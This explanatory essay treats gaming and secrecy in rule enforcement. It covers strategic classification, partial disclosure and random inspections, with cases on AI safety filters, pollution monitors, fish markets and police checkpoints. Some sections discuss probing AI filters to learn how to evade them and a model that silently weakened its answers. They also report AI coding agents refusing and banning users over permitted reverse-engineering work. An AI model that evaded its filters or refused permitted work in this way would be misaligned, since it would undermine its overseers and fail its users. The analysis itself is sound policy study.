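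| Uses per day | Gain if a version lasts a year | Gain if it lasts 30 days | Gain if it lasts one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 182,500 | 15,000 | 500 |

If the classifier changes yearly, both people in the table have a reason to game it. Monthly changes deter the occasional user, but the heavy user profits from gaming the classifier even if it changes daily. This fits Bambauer and Zarsky's warning that frequent changes reduce gaming overall but reward the most dedicated and best-funded gamers.

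Retraining the classifier may also fail to produce a stable outcome. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that most models stop after the enforcer has published one classifier and people have responded once. When Dalvi and colleagues let their spammer and filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer would add words that looked innocent, and the retrained filter would learn to associate them with spam. Once the spammer dropped those words, they began to look innocent again and could be reused. The improved filter still outperformed the ordinary one in every round. Each round of retraining also needs new labelled examples, which are expensive and become available only after the evasion has begun.

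Making a classifier less predictable also hurts honest people who had learned the boundary in order to comply, such as a business that designed a product around what a filter used to allow. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) observes that people can respond to a classifier only if they can anticipate it. That applies to improvement as much as to gaming. If the marketplace changed its criteria every week, sellers would have little reason either to buy reviews or to become more reliable in the ways it measures.

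An enforcer can avoid part of this burden by keeping the rule stable and changing only how it detects breaches. A ban on spam can stay the same for ten years while the filter changes every night, and people who don't send spam don't need to learn how the filter works. This helps people whose conduct is clearly allowed more than those close to the boundary, because a new version may block what the old one allowed. The enforcer can help people near the boundary by testing each update on cases it has already allowed and giving notice before making the filter stricter. Updates that only loosen a filter need less warning. For example, when Anthropic's rewritten biology filter began diverting fewer requests in August 2026, people whose requests had already passed had little to lose.

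## Keeping the rule secret

An enforcer that doesn't want to keep changing its classifier may try to hide it instead. It can publish the rule but hide the test for breaking it. The US tax code is public, but the Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to choose returns for audit, and doesn't tell taxpayers how their own returns scored. An enforcer can also hide the verdict, by letting people believe they have passed when they haven't.

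### The case for secrecy and its limits

Most arguments for keeping a rule secret hold that people would game it if they knew it. If taxpayers knew which returns looked suspicious, people whose returns looked normal could cheat more safely. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects similar arguments from police forces, credit bureaus and insurers. American police have refused to explain how they use devices that track mobile phones, and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold their techniques if disclosure could help people evade the law. Four insurers kept their scoring models from a consumer group partly by claiming that secrecy served the public.

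The simple model of deterrence partly supports the argument. In the earlier example, a disguised breach cost 30 in total and brought a gain of 50. If people first have to spend 25 on discovering the disguise, the total cost rises to 55 and evasion is no longer worthwhile. But once the first evader shares the disguise, evasion costs everyone else 30 again. Secrecy therefore works better against isolated people than against people who talk to each other.

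Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming can be a problem but think enforcers exaggerate it. In their view, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only when the proxy is loosely tied to what the enforcer cares about, people can alter it, and altering it causes wrong decisions.

Software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, for instance, relies on many imprecise proxies. A clerk may have mistyped the number of past arrests, and a field labelled "good behaviour" may reflect a guard's prejudice. Yet prisoners who read the formula can't undo an arrest or edit the database. Usually they can change the result only by behaving differently, which may be what the parole board wants.

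A classifier's decisions may still be right when people can alter the proxy it uses. Some people become more deserving, and others correct a mistake the classifier would have made about them. The reliable sellers altered the proxy when they bought reviews to reach the 0.9 threshold, but the marketplace wanted to admit them.

The table applies the three conditions to tests from earlier sections and to a credit score.

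| Test | Is the proxy loose? | Can people alter it? | Do alterations cause wrong decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement age for pilots | Yes | No | No |
| Years of bills paid on time | Less so | Slowly, mostly by paying bills | Rarely |
| Seller's review score | Yes | Yes, for a price | Yes, if undeserving sellers can afford it |
| Words of a request to a chatbot | Yes | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes |

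A chatbot filter meets all three conditions, so the case for secrecy is much stronger for it than for credit scores. Even so, its operator can publish the forbidden categories, the error rates and the way to appeal without revealing which features the filter relies on. Cofone and Strandburg want policy debates to focus on what to disclose, since few cases call for disclosing everything or nothing. They also point out that enforcers partly decide how easy their tests are to game. An enforcer that can hide a cheap, loose proxy has less reason to pay for a better one, and outsiders are less likely to discover how bad it is.

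### When secrecy makes the enforcer less accurate

Hardt and colleagues assumed that everyone knows the classifier. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, kept their method for choosing a classifier but hid the result from the people it judged. Each person sees some other people's features and verdicts, and guesses the rule from them. If *f* is the real classifier and *g* is people's guess, the "price of opacity" is

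err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*).

The first term is the enforcer's error rate when people respond to their guess of the classifier, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real one. If the difference is positive, the enforcer would make fewer mistakes by publishing the classifier.

In the marketplace, for example, sellers can raise their scores by up to 0.2, so a published threshold of 0.9 admits exactly the deserving ones, those who started at 0.7 or above. This works only because sellers know how far to raise their scores.

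| Real threshold | What sellers believe | Deserving sellers rejected | Undeserving sellers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 (published) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Nothing, so nobody buys reviews | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 (leaked) | 0 | 200 |

If the marketplace hides the 0.9 threshold and sellers think it is 0.8, those between 0.7 and 0.8 pay for reviews and still fail. Those between 0.8 and 0.9 think they are safe, do nothing, and fail too. A guess that is wrong by only 0.1 leads to 200 mistakes, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

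Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose verdict changes because of secrecy in their model would have passed under the open rule and fails under the secret one. They also give a condition that guarantees a positive price. Let *E* be the share of people whose verdict changes. For some of them, the open rule's verdict was a mistake, so secrecy corrects it. These people can't make up more than err(*f*, *f*) of the population, because that is the open rule's whole error rate. Everyone else in *E* is a new mistake. New mistakes must therefore outnumber corrections whenever

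*E* > 2 err(*f*, *f*).

The researchers tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending site, using simulated applicants who could alter six details, such as their available credit. When applicants had few examples to learn from, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the qualified applicants were denied loans they would have received under an open rule. When each applicant had 4,096 examples, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

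Secrecy also favoured applicants with useful contacts. The researchers used Prosper's social network to work out what individual members could have learned from people they knew. One member would have got a loan by reporting her real details, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She drew the wrong conclusion from their results and changed her application, and the lender refused her. Another member gave up because the results of her few contacts made approval look harder than it was.

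These results apply to an enforcer that adjusts its classifier for gaming and then hides it. The fourth row of the table shows the alternative that defenders of secrecy have in mind, an unadjusted threshold that is completely secret. It makes no mistakes and imposes no burden on sellers, but it fails badly if it leaks. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price of opacity is negative. But an enforcer can't sensibly rely on people to respond correctly to a rule it won't show them.

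### Telling people part of the rule

An enforcer can also disclose part of its rule, such as a range of possible thresholds. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models an enforcer that already has a classifier and chooses how much to reveal about it. People in the model start with shared beliefs about what the classifier might be and choose the action that gives them the best result on average.

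Suppose the marketplace sets its threshold at 0.7 but tells sellers only that it is either 0.7 or 0.9, and sellers consider these equally likely. They now see only a 50% chance that raising a score to 0.7 will get them in, so an undeserving seller won't pay more than 0.5 to do it. Sellers with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 still buy reviews, but those between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer do. The number of undeserving sellers who get in falls from 200 to 100.

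Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume more cautious people, who change their features only if the change guarantees a pass. The enforcer announces a set of classifiers, *S*, which must include the real one, and each person chooses the *z* that maximises

min *f*(*z*) over all *f* in *S*, minus *c*(*x*, *z*).

Cautious sellers prepare for 0.9. Nobody below 0.7 can afford that, so no undeserving seller gets in.

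| Announcement (real threshold 0.7) | Sellers' attitude | Undeserving sellers who pass | Spent by undeserving sellers | Spent by deserving sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.7" | Any | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| "0.7 or 0.9" | Weigh the odds | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| "0.7 or 0.9" | Prepare for the worst | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If sellers are cautious, the vague announcement has the same result as publishing a threshold of 0.9, including the 100 that deserving sellers spend. But a reliable seller with a score of 0.8 who refuses to buy reviews would fail a published threshold of 0.9, yet passes under the vague announcement because the real threshold is 0.7. Partial disclosure can therefore protect people who won't game the system.

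Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that vagueness about a threshold alone has only a limited effect, equivalent to making it harder for people to change their features. Vagueness about what the test measures can achieve more. In their example, a firm tells job applicants that their interview will cover either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, but not both. Applicants who know only one subject then have to learn the other or risk being tested on it, while those who are good at both are unaffected.

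In an experiment with artificial data, a classifier that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time, and one that allowed for it was right 88.4%. Announcing two possible classifiers raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. But in another artificial example, the burden on deserving people first fell as the set of possible classifiers grew, then rose moderately. A regulator concerned about that burden might therefore allow some vagueness but cap the size of the set.

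The researchers also used employment records from Alabama, again with simulated responses. Accuracy rose as they allowed the enforcer to be vaguer, then levelled off. But when the enforcer designed its classifier for full disclosure and added the vagueness afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance. A company takes this second approach when it builds a filter first and decides later how little to say about it.

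Both models depend on how people handle uncertainty, and a company rarely knows whether its users weigh the odds or prepare for the worst. The advantage of secrecy may also be temporary, since people who pool their results can work out which of the announced tests is in use.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. The company said it had tuned the filters cautiously so that it could release the model soon. According to its early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched models.

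The announcement did not list another restriction, on developing frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the kind Anthropic builds. The company described it only in its system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and risks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording in a blog post on 10 June. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself rather than hand them to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

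So Anthropic disclosed that the limit existed, and roughly what it covered, but hid each verdict. Hiding the verdict protects against gaming much better than hiding the test. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer could find a way to disguise its messages only because it saw which ones got through. Someone who always gets an answer, and can't tell a weakened one from an ordinary one, learns much less from each attempt.

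Honest users also learn less. A researcher who gets bad advice about training a model can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic intervened, and users can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. People whose requests never triggered the limit have the same doubt. The average of 0.03% doesn't show how much the limit might have affected particular customers. If the affected organisations used Fable 5 about as much as others did, the limit would have applied to around 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use it more than most, which would lower that share.

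Anthropic had separate reasons for imposing the limit and for keeping it secret. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the limit to concern about speeding up AI development, particularly about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. The company's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the *System Card* argues that a technical limit also restrains those most willing to break the terms.

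Anthropic abandoned the secrecy on 11 June, after researchers protested, and explained why it had chosen it. According to Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly "with very few false positives". This implies that a visible filter ready at the same time would have flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From then on, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

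The protest doesn't show that users reject all secrecy, because they were objecting to several things at once. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies", but he also wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, visible or not. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent with the company's principles, and criticized the hidden limit more harshly. A hidden limit on advice about nerve agents might have caused much less anger, because few people have a legitimate need for that advice and the limit wouldn't hinder Anthropic's competitors.

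The episode also does not show how much precision Anthropic lost by making the limit visible. In the revised system card, Anthropic gives no new estimate of affected traffic. It says the filter targets a narrow range of work and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but also that it prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner. By September, frontier model development was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates Anthropic reported. That suggests a visible filter can become fairly precise within about three months, but Anthropic has not shown how many forbidden requests each version missed. It would need both figures to show that secrecy helped, and it had little time to collect them for the hidden version, which it withdrew after two days.

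### What testers could measure once the filters were visible

Visible filters still caused trouble for people who test AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reported that several organisations found Fable 5 refused parts of their tests or passed them to Opus 4.8. Vals AI, which scores models on economically useful tasks, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

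Testers then had to decide how to score refusals. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and one counting every refusal as a failure.

| Vals AI's test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly changed, but on the science questions Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Both rankings are useful, because a scientist using Anthropic's app gets something close to the second-place performance, while a developer whose program can't switch models gets the 94th-place performance.

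The share of refused work also varied much more than the company's average suggests. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, saw Opus 4.8 take over on about 8% of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, the figure was about 35%. The pass rate was 22.8% on the assignments Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic's figure of under 5% counted ordinary sessions, so it is a poor guide for the minority of users who spend their day on graduate-level science.

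Even a visible switch could be easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing. If the original limit had stayed in place, testers whose tasks involved building a language model would have recorded the weakened answers as the best Fable 5 could do. Because the switch was disclosed, testers could separate the model's ability from the effect of the filters and publish both.

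The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the test's private questions for 30 days. The foundation hides the questions to stop developers from training on them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for hiding its limit.

### Narrower filters, charges and delay

After it gave up secrecy, Anthropic still had to reduce false positives without making the filters easier to evade. At launch, it had warned that Fable 5 would at first pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and had promised to pass on fewer over time. The August update to the biology filter partly fulfilled that promise. For about two months before then, many harmless questions from biologists had gone to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic released Fable 5 before narrowing the filter.

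Showing users a filter's decisions also makes the filter easier to study. Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message and try again. This helps a student who phrased a question badly, but the block notice gives an attacker the same information. Some blocked requests incur a charge, so gathering this information can cost an attacker money.

At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent. The 9,000 to 261,000 test messages that Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed would therefore cost between $90 and $2,610 if every one were blocked and billed. Spam filters are much simpler than Fable 5's filters, so the number of attempts could be very different. Such charges would discourage curious users more than well-funded attackers. Warnings and bans probably do more to stop someone who has to try thousands of times.

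By late November, Anthropic had chosen to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

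In June, Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and it accepted a hidden limit in one area and many false positives in others. A delay gives its engineers time to make its filters visible and precise, but everyone has to wait for the new models, including users whose requests no filter would flag. The June reversal may not have caused the pause, since Amodei's essay is about the risks of AI in general. A delay at one company does little to stop misuse if people can get a similar model elsewhere.

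### The accidental bans on Codex

OpenAI's enforcement in the autumn of 2026 shows what can happen when a company publishes a rule but not where it draws the line in practice. People had been using AI agents to reverse-engineer gadgets they owned, working out how the software functioned without the maker's help. Some put new operating systems on their televisions, and others revived devices their makers had abandoned. Then the agents began to refuse this work. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), published by 404 Media on 10 November, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported warnings, restrictions and bans for "cyber abuse", and users of Claude Code reported refusals.

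Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the company had no rule against reverse engineering with Codex, that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that a fix was coming. The users had understood the rule correctly, but the software was enforcing a stricter, unwritten one.

*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, a report on the website VPNLab, dates the first complaint of a ban to 12 October and Gogineni's reply to 26 October. OpenAI did not say whether users would get their accounts back. It also did not say how many accounts the mistake affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate or tell whether a few angry posts represent a dozen accounts or many thousands.

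The hidden boundary did more harm here than on Fable 5 because the sanction was a ban. One user who had worked on Samsung televisions said the ban had cost about $500. If reviving an old television is worth $20 to someone and a ban would cost them $500, a 4% chance of a mistaken ban is enough to make the project not worth trying. A visible refusal would take only a few minutes of their time. An enforcer that can't say where its boundary lies therefore has good reason to refuse requests near it and reserve bans for repeated or obvious breaches.

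Some users responded by leaving. Matt Brown, a security consultant who analyses devices, told 404 Media that the large companies' safeguards "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had begun buying hardware to run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and had used one to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Most owners of a broken television lack the equipment and skill to do the same, so the safeguards' mistakes affect them more. When a model runs on someone's own computer, no AI company can see the requests, refuse them or ban the user, even if the user is planning a crime.

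## Making inspections unpredictable

A secret test protects an enforcer only until somebody works it out. Random inspection avoids this weakness because the enforcer can publish the rule, the test and the probability of an inspection, and withhold only the date of the next one. If it decides at random each morning whether to inspect that day, nobody can leak the date in advance. Only the timing is random, so the verdict still depends on what the inspector finds.

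Inspections matter where checking everything would cost too much. A camera can read every passing number plate, but a person has to collect the filter from an air monitor, search a fish stall or hold a breathalyser.

### The inspection game

Suppose a factory gains 10 each day it dumps its waste into a river instead of treating it. The fine is 90, and the inspector can visit only one day in six. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The inspector chooses when to check, the factory chooses when to comply, and each tries to anticipate the other.

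If the inspector publishes the inspection dates, the factory complies on the day of the visit, when dumping would bring 10 and cost 90. It dumps on the other five days and gains 50, but its record shows no breaches because the inspector never finds one.

Now suppose the inspector rolls a die every morning and visits whenever it shows a six. Dumping then carries an expected fine of 90 ÷ 6 = 15 every day. That is more than the gain of 10, so the factory complies on all six days. The inspector makes the same number of visits on average and threatens the same fine, but protects the river for six days instead of one.

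Random visits lose this advantage if dumping is worth 20 a day. The expected fine is still 15 a day, so the factory dumps every day, gaining 120 over six days and paying 90 in fines on average. With scheduled visits, the river is at least clean on the day of the visit, because the factory would be sure to pay 90 for a gain of 20 if it dumped that day.

The inspector can do better than both methods by concentrating the visits on fewer days. By Becker's formula, the chance of a visit has to exceed 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%, to deter the factory. An inspector who averages one visit every six days can give four of those days a 25% chance each by never visiting on the other two. The expected fine on each of those four days is then 22.5, so the factory complies on all of them.

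| Value of a day's breach | Days protected by a calendar | Days protected by random visits over all six days | Days protected by random visits over the best number of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Visits can also be predictable because of how the inspector picks the days. An agency might require exactly one visit in every six-day period. Even if the inspector picks the day at random, the factory knows after the visit that it is safe until the next period begins, which gives it an average of 2.5 safe days per period. Rolling the die every morning removes those safe days, although some weeks will then have no visits and others several.

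### Why the inspector can publish the odds

Knowing that the chance of inspection is one in six doesn't help the factory pick a safe day, whereas people who know a published threshold know exactly how far to raise their scores. An inspector can therefore announce the odds if they are high enough to deter, and has good reason to if people think checks are rarer than they are. If people overestimate the odds, publishing the true figure could weaken deterrence.

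Keeping the promise is harder. When everyone complies, inspectors find nothing, and the agency is tempted to save money by skipping visits. Suppose a visit costs the agency 6 and catching a breach is worth 30 to it. If the factory always complied, the agency would stop visiting, and the factory would start dumping again. Without a binding promise, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The agency visits on one day in nine, which makes the expected fine equal to the factory's gain of 10 from dumping. The factory dumps on one day in five, which makes the expected benefit of a visit equal to its cost of 6.

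A bigger fine doesn't reduce the dumping in this situation. If the fine doubles to 180, the agency can visit half as often and still leave the factory with nothing to gain or lose by dumping. The factory still dumps one day in five, because how often it dumps depends only on what a visit costs the agency and what the agency gains by catching it. In Becker's formula, a higher fine always deters more because the formula holds the chance of a penalty constant.

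Commitment changes the outcome. If the agency announces odds of one in six and has to stick to them, the factory complies every day. The river stays clean, and the agency spends an average of 1 a day on visits that find nothing. Outsiders can check that the agency is keeping its promise by counting its visits. Odds of one in six imply about 61 visits a year, and an agency that made only 20 would have trouble attributing the shortfall to chance. The agency can also leave the draw to software, so that no manager has to decide each morning whether a visit is worthwhile.

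### What a known time or place gives away

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long published a calendar like the one in the example. More than 1,200 sites measure particulate matter, tiny particles in the air, for the agency. Most monitors trap the particles on a filter, which staff have to collect and take to a laboratory. To save money, many sites take a sample only every sixth day, and the EPA posts the coming year's dates online. The six-day cycle covers every day of the week over time, so the samples should represent ordinary air as long as nobody changes their behavior to fit the calendar.

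Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 sites that sampled the air once every six days, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution hardly differed among the five unmonitored days. When one of these sites closed, the gap around it disappeared, although the EPA's six-day monitoring calendar continued. Sites that sampled every day showed no such cycle. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the monitoring.

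The gap was widest in the counties most at risk of breaking the federal limits. Counties that break them face tighter controls on their factories and can lose federal money for roads. The gap was over 7% where the previous month's average had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual limit. Zou found no gap where the air had recently been far cleaner than the limit required.

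Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimates that this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the gap probably has other causes. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These companies pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they can cut back for a day.

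Even a small gap can decide whether a county passes. If ground readings show the same gap as the satellite's, a county whose air averages 15.1 would record about 14.9 and stay under the limit. The calendar still seems to have reduced pollution. When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that the EPA had been monitoring and barely changed on the rest, which suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days. The outcome resembles that of the calendar in the inspection game, with one cleaner day in six.

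These sites all followed published dates, so the study can't show how well random ones would have worked. The EPA had chosen a regular cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random schedule. More frequent checks seemed to help, even with published dates. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant.

Continuous monitoring covers every day but can still leave some places unmonitored. Between 2012 and 2014, China connected its air monitoring stations to an automated, real-time system that left local officials almost no way to alter the readings. The central government also set pollution targets for cities and judged each city by the average reading from its stations. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite measurements before and after the change.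 Pollution near the automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away.

Automated air pollution monitoring had a small and statistically insignificant city-wide effect, according to Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, a summary of the research for policymakers. Officials had concentrated on areas within about 3 km of a monitor. The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, such as limits on traffic and coal. Satellites also became 10.1% less likely to detect industrial activity near monitors than in unmonitored areas.

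The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating data under the old system. It looks as though officials who could no longer change the numbers cleaned the air around the instruments instead. That is an improvement on false data, since people near a monitor do breathe cleaner air. But monitors are more common in richer, more urban areas, so residents there get a disproportionate share of the benefit. An agency can't move a monitoring station every night, so Yang and colleagues suggest adding satellites and mobile monitors, which would make it much harder for local officials to clean only the air that is measured.

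### Surprise visits to fish markets and roads

The American and Chinese studies show how people respond when they know the schedule or location of checks, but neither compares predictable checks with unpredictable ones. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment with Chile's fisheries agency that did. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and overfished species, every September while it breeds. Market vendors travel between neighbourhoods on set days of the week in groups called circuits. In September 2015 the researchers randomly assigned 106 circuits to different kinds of inspection or to none.

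Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a consistent schedule, such as the same weekdays at 9 a.m., and 44 on days the researchers varied at random. Some circuits got one visit a week and others got two. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

To measure illegal sales, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers to look like ordinary customers and try to buy hake. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when they saw none on display. The table compares inspected circuits with circuits that had neither inspections nor a public information campaign.

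| Type of visit | Change in the share of stalls selling hake | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | −19.2 percentage points | $4.51 |
| Predictable | −6.0 percentage points | $13.11 |
| Once a week | −16.2 percentage points | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 percentage points | $17.79 |

If predictability made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance less than 4% of the time (*p* = 0.036). The gap between one and two visits a week could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.280). Allowing for sampling error, unpredictable visits may have reduced sales by anywhere from 1 to 38 percentage points. Sales also fell steeply in the uninspected markets, so the figures show only the extra fall in the inspected ones.

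The predictable visits probably failed because vendors worked around them. A given vendor was more likely to sell hake on weekdays and in markets that inspectors had not visited, and some vendors closed their stalls on days they expected an inspector. This part of the evidence is weaker because the agency chose which markets to visit within a circuit, partly for its own convenience.

The size of the fine helps explain why surprise visits could work. A vendor who earns $100 a week over four market days makes about $25 a day. Even if all of that came from hake, a $200 fine would deter her once the chance of a visit exceeded one in eight. One random visit a week gives her a one in four chance of being visited on any market day. With a $50 fine, the same visits would have deterred hardly anyone who depended on hake.

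Drivers can change their route, much as vendors can change their market. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Rajasthan, India, that randomly assigned 223 police stations to different kinds of sobriety checkpoint or to none. The head of each station first named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Stations in the fixed group held every checkpoint at the best place and on the best day of the week, as far as possible. Stations in the rotating group moved between the three places on random days. Checkpoints ran from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, in campaigns lasting one to three months.

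| Police stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All stations with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The figures cover the campaign and the 90 days after it. The study's abstract attributes the falls of 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints, but its detailed results give them as the average for all stations with checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents significantly more than fixed ones did. The difference in deaths, which are rarer, could be due to chance.

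Rotation worked better even though it sent police to less promising roads two-thirds of the time. But the fixed group kept both the same road and the same day, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of predictability drivers exploited. A police force that varied the day but not the road might get much of the benefit or very little.

### What people learn from each check

An inspection deters people by showing them that the authorities are watching, but it also shows them how the authorities look. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak include both effects in a model of a vendor who can sell openly, sell in secret or not sell. In the notation of Becker's formula, if concealment costs *c* and defeats a share *g* of inspections, selling in secret brings

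*b* − *pF*(1 − *g*) − *c*.

Each visit raises the vendor's estimate of *p*, which discourages selling, but it also shows her where the inspector searches, which raises *g*, the chance that concealment works. In the example with a gain of 10 and an expected fine of 15, suppose concealment costs 1. Breaking the rule becomes profitable again once concealment works more than 40% of the time, even though the inspector comes as often and as unpredictably as before.

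Vendors in Chile learned in this way. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. The law made no exception for frozen hake, but inspectors were lenient about it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" fish. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid it or claimed it was frozen, and after a fourth visit, virtually all of them did.

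This could be why two visits a week appeared to work less well than one. In a simulation by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, frequent visits reduced sales faster at first, but vendors also learned to conceal their fish sooner, so for a while the frequent visits did worse. They did better again once vendors had nothing left to learn. The experiment lasted one month and the difference was not statistically significant, so it gives an agency little reason to halve its inspections. But the agency does have a reason to vary what inspectors look for, because vendors can keep hiding fish in a cooler if inspectors arrive on random days but never open it.

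News of inspections also spreads. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 km of an inspected one hid or "froze" their hake, while none did so in uninspected markets farther away. In Rajasthan, Banerjee and colleagues would have expected a sharp drop in drunk drivers in the days just after a checkpoint if word had spread quickly, but they found no such drop. People who work side by side probably share news faster than drivers on quiet rural roads.

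Drivers still learned from what they saw themselves. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks went by, and fewer still where they held checkpoints more often. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught per night stayed almost steady. The accident figures suggest that many drunk drivers avoided the fixed checkpoints by taking another road, so a police chief might have mistaken the fall in arrests for a sign that those checkpoints were working.

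After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint at each station's second-best place. Stations with rotating checkpoints, which had used that place before, caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than stations without a campaign. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer, although they had never held a checkpoint there. The 32% difference could be due to chance, and once the researchers allowed for the time since the last regular checkpoint, the reduction seemed to wear off after 39 days. Banerjee and colleagues think that drivers who met the police on one road also suspected the next most obvious one, so they avoided the police by taking the third, where they least expected a check.

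Both experiments began where people were used to almost no enforcement. Surveyors visited Rajasthan stations outside the campaign on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven of those nights. Some of the effect may therefore have come from people's surprise at being checked at all, and the trials were too short to show what happens when random checks become routine. The American data cover 13 years, long enough to show that people keep exploiting a predictable schedule. No comparably long study shows whether people eventually learn to evade random checks.

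### Known odds and vague odds

An agency can also keep the odds of inspection secret. Many people dislike uncertainty, so this may deter them more, though it makes no difference to someone who cares only about the average outcome and estimates the odds correctly. *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) reports an experiment that held the expected penalty constant while making either the size of the actual penalty or the probability of receiving it uncertain. Both kinds of uncertainty increased deterrence. The paper concludes that law shouldn't always try to be as predictable as possible.

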